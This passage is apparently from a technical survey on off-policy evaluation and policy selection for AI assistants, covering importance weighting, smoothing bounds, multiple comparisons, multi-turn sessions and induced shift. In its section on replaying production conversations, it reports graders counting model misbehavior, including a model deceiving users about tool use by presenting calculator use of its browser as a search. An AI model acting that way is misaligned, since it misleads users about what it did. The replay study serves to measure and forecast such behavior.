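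Large terms shrink much more than small ones, which hardly change. With $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{n}$ and 2,000 rounds, an approved way-3 answer contributes 13.7 to B's sum instead of 16. A row with a weight of 1,000 would contribute 141.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true value satisfies

$$V(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\exp\!\Big(\lambda \hat V_\lambda(\pi) - \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\Big) - 1\right].$$

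This holds for any sample size if the rows are independent, the propensities are right and the developer fixes $\lambda$ in advance. It holds even without overlap, because when rewards are never negative, missing actions can only lower the score. The term with $\delta$ is the same for every policy, so the candidate with the best lower bound is the one with the highest smoothed score.

The choice of $\lambda$ can still change which candidate scores highest. The table gives smoothed scores for the example, again assuming that every event occurs as often as expected. The last column uses the larger $\lambda$ that Sakhi and colleagues recommend for their selection guarantee when there are ten candidates.

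| | True value | 2,000 rounds, $\lambda = 0.022$ | 20,000 rounds, $\lambda = 0.007$ | 20,000 rounds, $\lambda = 0.024$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 0.609 | 0.602 | 0.607 | 0.602 |
| Candidate A | 0.622 | 0.611 | 0.618 | 0.610 |
| Candidate B | 0.652 | 0.575 | 0.624 | 0.569 |

At 2,000 rounds, smoothing selects A, whereas the bound on the gain selects the logging policy. Smoothing compares the policies' own lower bounds and doesn't require evidence that the winner beats the logging policy. At 20,000 rounds, smoothing with the smaller $\lambda$ selects B, and smoothing with the larger $\lambda$ selects A.

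The guarantee limits how much worse the selected policy can be than the best of $m$ candidates. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \lambda\, S_\lambda(\pi^*) + \frac{2\ln(2m/\delta)}{\lambda n}, \qquad S_\lambda(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(wr)^2}{1+\lambda w r}\right].$$

The guarantee depends on coverage of only the best policy, so poor coverage of bad candidates does not weaken it. Setting $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln(2m/\delta)/n}$ makes the right side $(1+S_\lambda(\pi^*))\,\lambda$. For 20,000 rounds, ten candidates, 95% confidence and B as the best policy, $\lambda$ is 0.0245 and $S_\lambda$ is 6.12, so the limit is $7.12 \times 0.0245 = 0.17$. The logging policy is only 0.043 worse than B, so any choice in the example would satisfy the guarantee. Lowering the limit to 0.030, the gap between A and B, would take about 1.1 million rounds.

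The bound on a single policy is more useful. Sakhi and colleagues compared several bounds on a public classification dataset with 18 possible actions. The table shows the distance between each bound and the true value, as a fraction of the true value. (Implicit exploration adds a constant to every propensity.)

| Rows | Self-normalized IPS, Efron–Stein | Clipped IPS, empirical Bernstein | Implicit exploration | Logarithmic smoothing |
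|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.373 | 0.362 |
| 2,048 | 0.649 | 0.441 | 0.171 | 0.159 |
| 16,384 | 0.257 | 0.138 | 0.041 | 0.035 |

Smoothing had the tightest bound at every size, though implicit exploration was close. In the assistant example with 2,000 rounds and $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{n}$, smoothing raises B's lower bound from 0.411 (the Bernstein value) to 0.511. For A, whose weights are small, it gives 0.547, slightly worse than the Bernstein value of 0.563.

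Sakhi and colleagues also tested policy selection on 11 datasets, with ten random seeds each. They used the rules to choose among the logging policy, an ideal policy and two policies trained on logged data. The counts below cover all 110 scenarios.

| Selection rule | Worse than the logging policy | Neither worse nor the best | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS score | 11 | 24 | 75 |
| Self-normalized IPS score | 10 | 15 | 85 |
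| Clipped IPS, empirical Bernstein bound | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Implicit exploration bound | 0 | 30 | 80 |
| Logarithmic smoothing bound | 0 | 24 | 86 |

All 11 of the harmful IPS choices came from datasets with fewer than 1,000 examples. The Bernstein rule avoided harm but rarely found the best policy because its bound is loose. Smoothing avoided harm and found the best policy about as often as self-normalized IPS. Even if the 110 scenarios were independent, zero harmful choices would be consistent with a true rate of almost 3%. Including an ideal policy also made the task easier than telling apart candidates as close as A and B.

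### What pessimism costs

A pessimistic developer passes over good candidates that the log covers poorly. At 2,000 rounds, the developer keeps the logging policy because way 3 is rare in the log, and so forgoes B's gain of 0.043 per interaction.

In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) study rules that adjust each option's average reward by a multiple of $1/\sqrt{n_i}$, where $n_i$ is the number of times the option appears in the log. Pessimistic rules subtract this adjustment and optimistic rules add it. They prove that pessimistic, optimistic and unadjusted rules all have the same worst-case loss, up to logarithmic factors.

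The rules differ a lot on particular logs, however. Pessimism works well if the log covers at least one good option well. Optimism works well if the log covers all the bad options well, because only good options can then have high upper bounds, but this condition is usually harder to meet. If chance decides which of $k$ options the log covers well, the theoretical limit on the loss is lower for pessimism than for optimism with probability at least $1-1/k$. In simulations with 100 options, pessimism did best when the logging policy mostly played a good option, and optimism did best when the log contained few examples of the good options. A deployed assistant's common actions are ones its developers chose because they seemed to work, so its log usually resembles the first case.

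If the developer cares about average results instead of the worst case, pessimism is harder to justify. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that choosing the action with the highest posterior mean reward gives the best average value if the developer's prior beliefs are right. Unlike a raw score, a posterior mean pulls noisy estimates toward the prior. Suppose past candidates' true gains over the logging policy were spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. At 2,000 rounds, B's estimated gain of 0.043 shrinks to 0.004 and A's gain of 0.013 shrinks to 0.009, so the developer would pick A. At 20,000 rounds, the shrunken gains are 0.022 for B and 0.012 for A, and the developer would pick B. Ranking by posterior mean is a sensible compromise for a developer with a good record of earlier releases, but selection optimism returns if the prior is too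 wide.

The best rule also depends on what happens after selection. In *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2020) draw many plausible sets of true values from a posterior distribution and choose the ranking that best serves the developer's goal on average. The goal might be low top-$k$ regret, the gap between the best policy overall and the best of the $k$ selected, or high top-$k$ precision, the share of the truly best $k$ policies among those selected. On a two-action problem and a simulated robot arm, matching the ranking to the goal worked best, and ranking by lower bounds almost always did worse than ranking by means. If several finalists will go to a limited live trial, an uncertain candidate such as B may be worth including because the trial can still reject it.

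### Correcting for many comparisons

For one candidate, a 95% lower bound is wrong 5% of the time. With ten independent candidates that are no better than the logging policy, the chance that at least one appears significantly better is $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$. With 100 candidates, it is over 99%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error by the number of candidates. A one-sided 95% bound then lies 1.645 standard errors below the estimate for one candidate, 2.58 for ten, 3.29 for 100 and 3.89 for 1,000. In the example with 20,000 rounds, correcting for ten candidates lowers B's bound on the gain from 0.011 to −0.008 and A's from 0.006 to 0.002, so the pessimistic rule would choose A.

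The correction is stricter than necessary when candidates are similar, because their errors are correlated. The developer can use the bootstrap to account for this. On each resample of the log, the developer measures how many standard errors each candidate's estimated gain moves from its original value, and records the largest upward movement. The developer then replaces the 2.58 with the 95th percentile of these maxima. However, both methods rely on the extreme tail of the error distribution, which is hard to estimate from the log when a few large weights dominate.

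Neither method properly accounts for an adaptive search, which uses earlier scores to decide which policies to try next. Counting only the 1,000 policies that Saito and Nomura's search tried would be too lenient, because different validation rows would have led the search to other policies. The guarantee for logarithmic smoothing has the same limitation, because it assumes the developer fixed the list of candidates before looking at the scores.

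### When the better policy usually loses

Even with only two candidate policies, choosing the one with the higher unbiased estimate can pick the worse policy more often than the better one. Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill call such a selection method unfair in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*. This can happen when the estimate of a policy's value is slightly too low on most logs and far too high on a few.

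If users approve of one rare action 80% of the time and of all others 60% of the time, the earlier candidate whose weight for that action is 1,000 is slightly better than the logging policy, at 0.62 against 0.60. But 85% of 2,000-round logs contain no approved example of the action, and in those logs IPS scores the logging policy higher. IPS is unbiased only because each approved example in the other logs adds 0.5 to the candidate's score, which offsets the low scores on average.

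Long sequences of actions make this much worse. Doroudi and colleagues simulated a chain of ten states in which moving left gives a reward of 1 and returns to the start. Moving right gives nothing until the last state, where each further move right gives 10. They logged data from a policy that moved left or right at random for 200 steps, then compared a policy that almost always moved left with a far better one that almost always moved right. With 1,000 logged sequences, IPS gave the worse policy the higher score about 60% of the time, and self-normalized IPS did so about 95% of the time. In another example, IPS gave a higher score to a policy that did well only in short sessions, because multiplying weights over a long session usually gives a tiny number.

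They prove that IPS is fair when

$$w_1^{\max}V_1^{\max} + w_2^{\max}V_2^{\max} \;\le\; |V_1-V_2|\,\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\ln 2}},$$

where $w^{\max}$ is a policy's largest possible weight and $V^{\max}$ its largest possible reward. For A and B this takes about 134,000 rounds, although IPS already prefers B in 69% of logs with 2,000. Another of their rules returns "No Fair Comparison" unless one policy leads by a wide enough margin. At 2,000 rounds and 95% confidence, B would have to lead by 0.57, so the rule would almost never give an answer. A developer can still adopt the idea of refusing to choose, using a tighter bound.

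### A final test on untouched data

The simplest protection against selection optimism is to score only the winning policy, once, on the reserved test part. The lucky errors that helped the policy win don't affect this score, however many candidates the search tried. But if the developer tests five equally good finalists and reports the best result, that result will be too high by about 1.16 standard errors on average. Selection optimism also builds up, more slowly, when a developer keeps revising a policy after disappointing tests.

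The test must also use the logged rewards. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that the direct method can remain optimistic even when the policy and the reward model used to evaluate it are trained on separate data. The reward model used to train the policy and the one used to evaluate it may share an error because of their form or because both pull uncertain predictions toward an average. If both overrate way 3 by 0.10 for short prompts, the policy learns to use way 3 on those prompts, and the second model overestimates its reward there by the same 0.10.

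Bastani and colleagues tested this in a simulation of assigning refugees to cities, where no policy could achieve higher employment than random assignment. Methods based on a predictive model still produced estimates of stable gains of around 60%. In the journal *Management Science*, 53 of 55 papers that reported improvements from data-driven policies relied on such methods. The policies may still have worked, and the team behind one real refugee-matching algorithm has since established gains without relying on a predictive model. IPS and doubly robust estimates on held-out rows avoid the problem when the propensities are known.

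A developer who can't spare test rows can try to subtract the optimism from the winning score. *Valuing Winners* (2026) warns that such corrections increase the variance, sometimes so much that the developer can no longer tell whether the winner is worth deploying. Another option is to plan for the test during selection. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) trades off a policy's expected value against its expected z-score (the gain divided by its standard error) in the later IPS test. With 2,000 test rounds, the expected z-scores are 0.96 for A and 0.69 for B, so A is more likely to pass the test even though B would be the better release.

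### Watching a growing log

Developers often check the scores every week and stop when one candidate is clearly ahead. Ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable when used this way, because each extra look is another chance for a random error to seem significant. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) uses confidence sequences, which are intervals computed over time with a chosen probability that all of them contain the true value.

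For $m$ candidates, the method computes an interval $[L_t(\pi), U_t(\pi)]$ for each policy after $t$ rounds, with an error probability of $\alpha/m$. The candidates still in contention are

$$S_t = \Big\{\pi : U_t(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi'} L_t(\pi')\Big\}.$$

With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the best policy always stays in the set of remaining candidates, so the developer can stop at any time. The logging policy may learn as it runs, provided that the system records its propensities. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the best two policies and the importance weights stay bounded, narrowing $m$ candidates to one takes on the order of $(\log m + \log\log(1/\Delta))/\Delta^2$ rounds. Doubling the number of candidates therefore adds few rounds, but halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed.

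In simulations, Molitor compared the method with a fixed sample large enough to find the best policy 90% of the time at an assumed gap. When the true gap was 25% larger than assumed, the method needed about 20% fewer rounds on average. When the gap was two to three times as large as assumed, it needed roughly 60% to 80% fewer.

The method also narrowed the choice from eight policies to three in an experiment on reducing the spread of misinformation, with 15,292 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria. It eliminated two policies after about 1,000 users and three more by about 13,000. The remaining three included the two that the original study had found most effective.

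The sequential method needs many rounds when candidates are close and the weights are large. In the assistant example, with the logging policy, A and B as the three candidates and no reward model, separating B from A would take about 330,000 rounds. A single planned test of the paired difference needs about 48,000 for 80% power. The sequential method needs more because it allows unlimited looks at the data and covers several candidates, and because it compares separate intervals, which loses the benefit of pairing.

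The method also requires overlap, and the policies' values must stay constant over time. If approval of way 3 falls during collection, as in the earlier example of drifting behavior, the method may eliminate the policy that would now be best.

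## Systems whose earlier actions shape their later inputs within a session

The estimates so far treat the contexts in the log as fixed and evaluate what a candidate would have done in them. In a conversation, though, the context includes the system's earlier replies and the user's reactions to them. The log therefore contains situations that the logging policy created, and a different policy would have created others. For example, after a coding agent edits the wrong file, the rest of its run takes place in a repository state that a better agent would not have produced.

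Let $h_t$ be everything that has happened in a session before turn $t$. Scoring a candidate's next reply on logged prefixes estimates

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{h_t\sim\pi_0}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid h_t)\,q(h_t,a)\Big],$$

whereas the candidate's value in deployment has $h_t\sim\pi$. The prefix score answers a narrower question: how good would the candidate's next reply be if the old system had conducted the conversation up to that point?

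Suppose sessions with the invented assistant have two turns, and a way-3 answer in the first turn lowers approval of the second answer by 0.20, perhaps because it leads users to ask harder follow-up questions. Only 5% of the logged second turns follow a way-3 answer, but 80% would under candidate B.

| | Average approval on logged prefixes | Average approval if deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 0.604 | 0.604 |
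| Candidate A | 0.617 | 0.612 |
| Candidate B | 0.647 | 0.572 |

The prefix score ranks B first, although B would be the worst of the three. A longer log would only give a more precise estimate of 0.647.

### Replaying production conversations on a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replays production conversations on models it has not yet released. The researchers sample user turns from recent ChatGPT conversations, discard everything after each one and have the candidate model write the next reply. Automated graders count how often the replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of GPT-5-series models.

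Replay needs no propensities or overlap, because the candidate policy writes its own replies. But no user reacts to those replies, so the method suits only outcomes that a grader can judge from the reply itself. Williams and colleagues call replay a single-turn approximation.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) checks its replay forecasts by running the same graders on real traffic after release, and reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. When a misbehavior's rate changed by at least that factor, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the 13 cases where OpenAI's older set of deliberately difficult prompts also gave a prediction, replay was right in 12 and the difficult prompts in 7. For GPT-5.4, replay did about as well overall as assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, and it was closer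 in only 11 of 20 categories.

Williams and colleagues also measured how much the old model's prefixes contributed to the error. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment and from its own, and compared the rates. If the test environment had matched production, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The largest actual error was a factor of 21, for a behavior in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test and production software.

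This is encouraging for replay, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are successive versions of one product, so the comparison is closer to the case of candidate A than to that of B. The outcomes also describe single replies, whereas approval or task completion can depend on a whole session. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do.

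Agents make replay harder because a single turn may involve hundreds of tool calls, each of which can change what the agent sees next. Giving an unreleased model live tools could cause the harms the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulator the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access. A judge model that saw one real and one simulated run mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked this extra information, the figure was 11.6%. The original run helps the simulator least when the candidate takes a very different path, and the old log is also least informative about the candidate in those cases.

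### Multiplying the weights over turns

Importance weighting can correct for the change in situations. The developer multiplies the weights of all the turns in a session and applies the product to the session's average reward $R_i$:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} w_{i,t}\Big)R_i .$$

The users' messages need no weights, because a user who has seen the same conversation responds the same way under either policy. In the two-turn example, this estimator gives B an expected score of 0.572, which is B's true value.

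Multiplying the weights across turns increases variance. If the weights are independent and each has mean square $m$, their product over $T$ turns has mean square $m^T$. With $m = 1.58$ for A and $m = 12.9$ for B, a log of 20,000 sessions has the following effective sample sizes.

| Turns per session | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 12,700 | about 1,550 |
| 3 | about 5,100 | about 9 |
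| 10 | about 200 | below 1 |

B would answer in way 3 throughout about half of its three-turn sessions. The logging policy does so in one session in 8,000, so the log contains only two or three such sessions. Over long agent runs, tiny differences between policies compound. If a candidate's mean squared weight is 1.02 per step, the effective sample size is 82% of the log after ten steps but only 2% after 200.

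Per-decision weighting reduces the variance by multiplying each reward only by the weights up to that turn:

$$\hat V_{\text{PD}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\prod_{u=1}^{t} w_{i,u}\Big)r_{i,t}.$$

Leaving out the later weights adds no bias, because later actions cannot change an earlier reward and the later weights average 1. If approval does not depend on earlier turns, this lowers the standard error of A's average approval over ten turns from 0.045 to 0.015, the same reduction as collecting nine times as many sessions. For B over three turns, the standard error falls from 0.23 to 0.10, which is still far too large for the estimate to be useful. The method requires a separate reward for each turn, so it gives no improvement if users only rate the session at the end.

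A developer who controls the logging can avoid multiplying per-step weights by drawing a configuration at random at the start of each session and keeping it until the end. Each session then counts as one action with one weight. With three equally likely configurations, the effective sample size for each is a third of the logged sessions, however long they are. This is essentially an A/B test, so it cannot evaluate a configuration that never ran, but it can evaluate new rules for deciding which user gets which configuration.

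### Value functions

A value function predicts what will happen later in the session, which removes the need for a product of weights. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total reward from now on if the system takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the candidate makes every later choice. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',\pi)\mid s,a\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $Q(s',\pi)$ is the average of $Q(s',a')$ over the candidate's choices, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count less. Fitted Q evaluation uses regression to find a function that approximately satisfies this equation on the logged turns.

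The log must then contain examples of each state and action the candidate would reach, but not of whole sequences. With 20,000 three-turn sessions, the log contains about 1,000 way-3 answers at each turn, even though almost no session consists only of way-3 answers.

The state must contain everything that affects what happens next, and the regression must be able to represent the value function. The full text of a conversation would meet the first condition, but no two long conversations are alike, so the developer has to summarize them or rely on a model to generalize. A summary can leave out something important, as when the sepsis log omitted glucose levels. Errors also spread to earlier turns, because the prediction for each turn becomes part of the regression target for the turn before.

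A compromise is to use weights for the first few turns and a model for the rest. Liu, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, studied one such estimator, MAGIC, which blends estimates that switch at different turns to minimize its estimated error. In a simulated 20-step problem, they gave it three models, two of which treated different states as identical. Choosing the model with the lowest estimated error worked much worse than always using the correct one. MAGIC underestimated each model's bias because it measured that bias against an estimate that used the same model. Cross-validation and checks against the other models helped, but did not match the correct model's accuracy.

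### Why the Bellman error misleads

With several fitted value functions for the same candidate policy, an obvious test is to see how well each satisfies the Bellman equation on held-out turns. The squared temporal-difference error averages $\big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma Q(s',\pi)\big)^2$. But its expected value is

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(Q-\mathcal{B}_\pi Q)^2\big]}_{\text{Bellman error}} + \;\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}\big(r+\gamma\, Q(s',\pi)\mid s,a\big)\big],$$

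where $\mathcal{B}_\pi Q$ is the right side of the Bellman equation with $Q$ in place of $Q^\pi$. The variance term depends on the value function under test, so the score favors functions that predict similar values for every next state.

Suppose the first answer in a two-turn session receives no reward and is equally likely to please or annoy the user. The user approves of the second answer, for a reward of 1, if and only if the first one pleased them. The correct value function predicts 0.5 at the start, then 1 for a pleased user or 0 for an annoyed one. A wrong value function predicts 0.6 at the start, then 0.75 or 0.25.

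| | Correct function | Wrong function |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted value of the policy | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Bellman error | 0 | 0.036 |
| Variance term | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| Squared temporal-difference error | 0.125 | 0.068 |

The wrong function has the lower score, and a longer log would not change that. Estimating the Bellman error without the variance term requires two independent outcomes from the same state and action, which a log of conversations almost never contains.

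### Comparing value functions in a tournament

Tournament methods avoid squaring the noisy errors. For the correct function, the temporal-difference errors average zero in every state, so they still average zero after multiplication by any function of the state and action. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, use the competing value functions as these multipliers. Their method, LSTD-Tournament, chooses the function $Q_i$ with the smallest value of

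$$\max_k\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n Q_k(s_j,a_j)\big\{Q_i(s_j,a_j)-r_j-\gamma\, Q_i(s'_j,\pi)\big\}\right|.$$

In the example, the expected loss is 0 for the correct function and 0.0375 for the wrong one.

The method comes from comparing two functions at a time. If one of the two is correct, a linear combination of them can represent the true value function, and a standard linear method can then tell which it is. The maximum extends this to $m$ functions. If the correct function is among them and values lie between 0 and $V_{\max}$, the chosen function's error in the policy's value is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

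$$\max_{i\neq i^\star}\frac{24\,V_{\max}^3}{\sigma_{\min}(A_{i,i^\star})}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(8m/\delta)}{n}} .$$

Here $i^\star$ is the correct function, and $\sigma_{\min}$ measures how well the log can separate it from function $i$. $\sigma_{\min}$ falls toward zero if the log covers the candidate policy poorly or if the two functions are nearly proportional. With 15 functions, 3,200 logged transitions, 95% confidence and $V_{\max}=1$, the bound is 1.18 even if $\sigma_{\min}$ is 1. The theorem therefore shows how the error shrinks as the log grows but gives no useful limit for a log of this size.

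Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested LSTD-Tournament on a simulated hopping robot, with 15 versions of the simulator that differed in gravity or noise. Some rival methods did better in particular settings but failed badly in others, while LSTD-Tournament was reliable throughout. Choosing was hardest when the versions differed moderately, because very similar versions all gave nearly the right value and very different ones were easy to tell apart. Leaving the true simulator out of the list increased every method's errors.

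That last case is the usual one in practice, and *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) proves a guarantee for it. The method, pairwise Bellman validation, multiplies the errors by the difference $h_{ij} = Q_i - Q_j$ between two functions. If $Q_j$ is close to the truth, this difference is close to $Q_i$'s error, so multiplying by it helps expose that error. The method then subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the difference, because otherwise a terrible $Q_j$ could make a good $Q_i$ look bad.

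They prove that the chosen function's error is at most

$$\|Q_{\text{best}}-Q^\pi\| + \frac{2}{\kappa}\,\|Q_{\text{best}}-\mathcal{B}_\pi Q_{\text{best}}\| + \frac{C}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(12K/\delta)}{n\,g}},$$

where $K$ is the number of functions, $C$ is a constant and $g\le 1$ accounts for dependence between successive turns. The first two terms do not shrink with more data, since a tournament cannot produce a function better than those entered.

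The constant $\kappa$ comes from a coercivity condition, which roughly requires that any difference between a function and the best one affect the Bellman check in proportion to its size. The condition always holds if the candidate policy itself produced a stationary log, but it can fail if another policy produced the log. A weighted version removes the need for this condition by weighting each state and action by the ratio of how often the candidate would visit it to how often the logging policy did. Computing this ratio doesn't require multiplying across turns, but the developer has to estimate it, which creates another model-selection problem.

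The table gives the average error in the policy's value. The robot errors are in units of total reward, and the last column gives errors as a fraction of the range of policy values in each environment.

| Selection method | Hopping robot | Hopping robot, poor coverage | Four robots, 220 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Bellman validation | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| Weighted version | 2.31 | 5.25 | 0.598 |
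| LSTD-Tournament | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| LSTD-Tournament, rescaled | 3.09 | 8.04 | 0.597 |
| Squared temporal-difference error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

All the tournaments clearly beat the squared error, but poor coverage more than doubled their errors. In the broader test, the tournaments differed very little, and their average error was about 60% of the range of policy values, which is too large for a developer to rely on the estimates to rank policies. In a separate test, each logged run followed one policy drawn at random at the start, and the policy under evaluation was among those drawn. The weighted version had the lowest average error in that test.

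### How many sessions selection can require

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, first posted in 2023, prove that finding the best policy is, in the worst case, no easier than measuring the value of each. A developer with a reliable way to select policies could use it to compare the policy of interest with an artificial one that collects a known reward and stops. The result would show whether the policy's value is above or below that reward, and the developer could estimate the value by repeating the comparison with other rewards.

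If sessions have $H$ steps with $A$ possible actions at each step, selecting a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best requires, in the worst case, at least on the order of $A^{H-1}/\varepsilon^2$ sessions, up to logarithmic factors. With three actions and ten steps, $A^{H-1}$ is 19,683. Particular problems can be much easier, such as when all the candidates are equally good, but a developer has to rely on some assumption to rule out the worst case.

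Importance sampling relies on overlap, and even then it can need exponentially many sessions. Fitted Q evaluation needs a log that covers the states and actions the candidates reach, and a suitable family of functions. Choosing the policy whose value function has the lowest Bellman error also requires the log to cover an optimal policy and at least one value function to be nearly optimal. For example, a function that predicts exactly 100 times the optimal values ranks the actions correctly, so its policy is optimal, but this method would reject it because its Bellman error is large.

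In small control problems, Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues found that fitted Q evaluation sometimes chose a policy whose value it had greatly overestimated. A two-stage method that used fitted Q evaluation to shortlist ten policies and the Bellman error to choose among them did consistently well. On logs from two Atari games, with half of the one million recorded transitions reserved for selection, neither fitted Q evaluation nor the Bellman-error method reliably beat choosing a policy at random.

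### Intervals from simulated logs

*Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes simulating new sessions instead of resampling whole logged ones. The method counts how often each state and action in the log led to each next state, and uses these frequencies to simulate many new logs under the logging policy. It then estimates the candidate's value from each simulated log and forms an interval from the spread of the estimates. Because the method can combine pieces of different sessions, it also works with incomplete ones.

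Wang and colleagues prove that the intervals become accurate as the log grows, provided the log covers every state and action the candidate reaches. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true value, and their average length, over 100 simulated logs. In the cliff problem, an agent crosses a grid and loses 50 points if it falls off the edge.

| Problem and number of sessions | Resampling sessions | Model-based bootstrap |
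|---|---|---|
| Two-state problem, 100 | 92%, length 1.53 | 93%, length 1.36 |
| Cliff, 50 | 93%, length 944 | 72%, length 687 |
| Cliff, 100 | 99%, length 67 | 86%, length 96 |
| Cliff, 200 | 94%, length 5.6 | 88%, length 5.6 |
| Cliff, 500 | 93%, length 3.5 | 95%, length 3.5 |

The model-based intervals are shorter in the easy problem, but in small logs from the harder one they miss the true value too often, probably because the simulation can only repeat transitions in the log. The method also needs a small, fixed set of states. It might suit an assistant whose sessions move between a few recorded stages, but not one whose state is the conversation's text. For most language-model logs, it is safer to resample whole sessions, or all of a user's sessions together if users return.

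### A health coach with seven users

Ozolcer and Bae applied off-policy evaluation to a deployed language-model coach that could search the web, run code on the user's health data and send email reminders. Seven students used it over several days, producing 350 turns in 23 sessions. To reconstruct the propensities, Ozolcer and Bae fitted one classifier to the choice of tool and another to the choice between concise and detailed answers, then multiplied the two predicted probabilities. They capped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of the weights.

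The evaluation compared four policies. It estimated tool outcomes with self-normalized inverse propensity scoring (IPS), and satisfaction with a doubly robust estimator corrected for missing ratings. The total score weights tool outcomes and satisfaction differently for users with low and high health literacy.

| Policy | Tool and engagement score | Satisfaction score | Total score, 95% interval |
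|---|---|---|---|
| Never use a tool | 0.328 | −0.623 | 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) |
| Always use a tool | 0.229 | −0.654 | 0.304 (0.001 to 0.524) |
| Simple rules | 0.309 | −0.625 | 0.006 (−0.111 to 0.174) |
| Rules adjusted for literacy | 0.253 | −0.656 | 0.113 (−0.016 to 0.284) |

The policy of always using a tool had the highest total, despite having the lowest tool and engagement score and almost the lowest satisfaction. The columns have different scales and do not add up to the total, so the table does not show why this policy came first. The ranking depends on how the total combines the parts. The intervals overlap, and the paper gives no paired interval for the difference between policies. Ozolcer and Bae also computed the intervals by resampling sessions rather than people, which treats one person's sessions as independent. Differences between users accounted for only 1.6% of the variance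 in ratings, which suggests that this assumption matters little for average ratings, but seven people are too few to be sure.

The next table shows the estimated effect of always using a tool instead of never using one, by group.

| Health literacy | Confidence in own abilities | Tool and engagement score | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | +0.575 | −0.107 |
| High | Low | +0.595 | +0.525 |
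| Low | Low | +0.165 | −0.431 |
| Low | High | −0.315 | −1.436 |

Ozolcer and Bae conclude that a policy with the best average can harm some users, and they recommend reporting results by group. The recommendation is sound, but the estimates are weak evidence about these groups. The paper divides seven people into four groups, so at least one group has only one person, and it gives no intervals by group. The figure of −1.436 may reflect one or two people's tastes.

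All these scores also come from situations that the original coach created. That coach used tools in up to 70% of mid-conversation turns but in only 26% of turns from the fifteenth on, and average ratings fell from 4.36 in the first five turns to 4.12 in the late turns. A coach that always used a tool would reach its fifteenth turn after fourteen tool calls in a row, and the log contains little evidence of how a user would feel by then. For this reason, Ozolcer and Bae claim only to compare policies turn by turn. They also list as limitations the small, narrow sample, the reconstructed propensities and the tool model's imperfect calibration.

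Ozolcer and Bae instead used simulated users to study effects across turns. Rewarding the coach for learning about the user in the first two turns raised the share of sessions that achieved their goal from 93.5% to as much as 97.0%. But the coach identified which of four types the user belonged to in at most 7.5% of runs, so a better understanding of the user is unlikely to explain the improvement. They leave a test with real users to future work.

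## Systems whose deployment changes users, traffic and training data

A policy can also change which sessions take place. Users who get good answers may bring harder problems, users who get bad ones may leave, and the developer may train the next version on data collected under the current one. The new policy then receives different contexts from those in the log, even if every conversation is a single turn. This change in inputs, caused by deploying the policy itself, is induced shift.

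### Two values for the same policy

Let $D_\pi$ be the distribution of contexts while policy $\pi$ is running, and let $q_\pi(x,a)$ be the mean reward of an action during that time. With logging policy $\pi_0$, the log can estimate only the first of these two values:

$$V_{\text{log}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\pi_0}}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,q_{\pi_0}(x,a)\Big], \qquad V_{\text{dep}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\pi}}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,q_{\pi}(x,a)\Big].$$

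Write $v_0(x)$ and $v_\pi(x)$ for the two sums in brackets. The gap is

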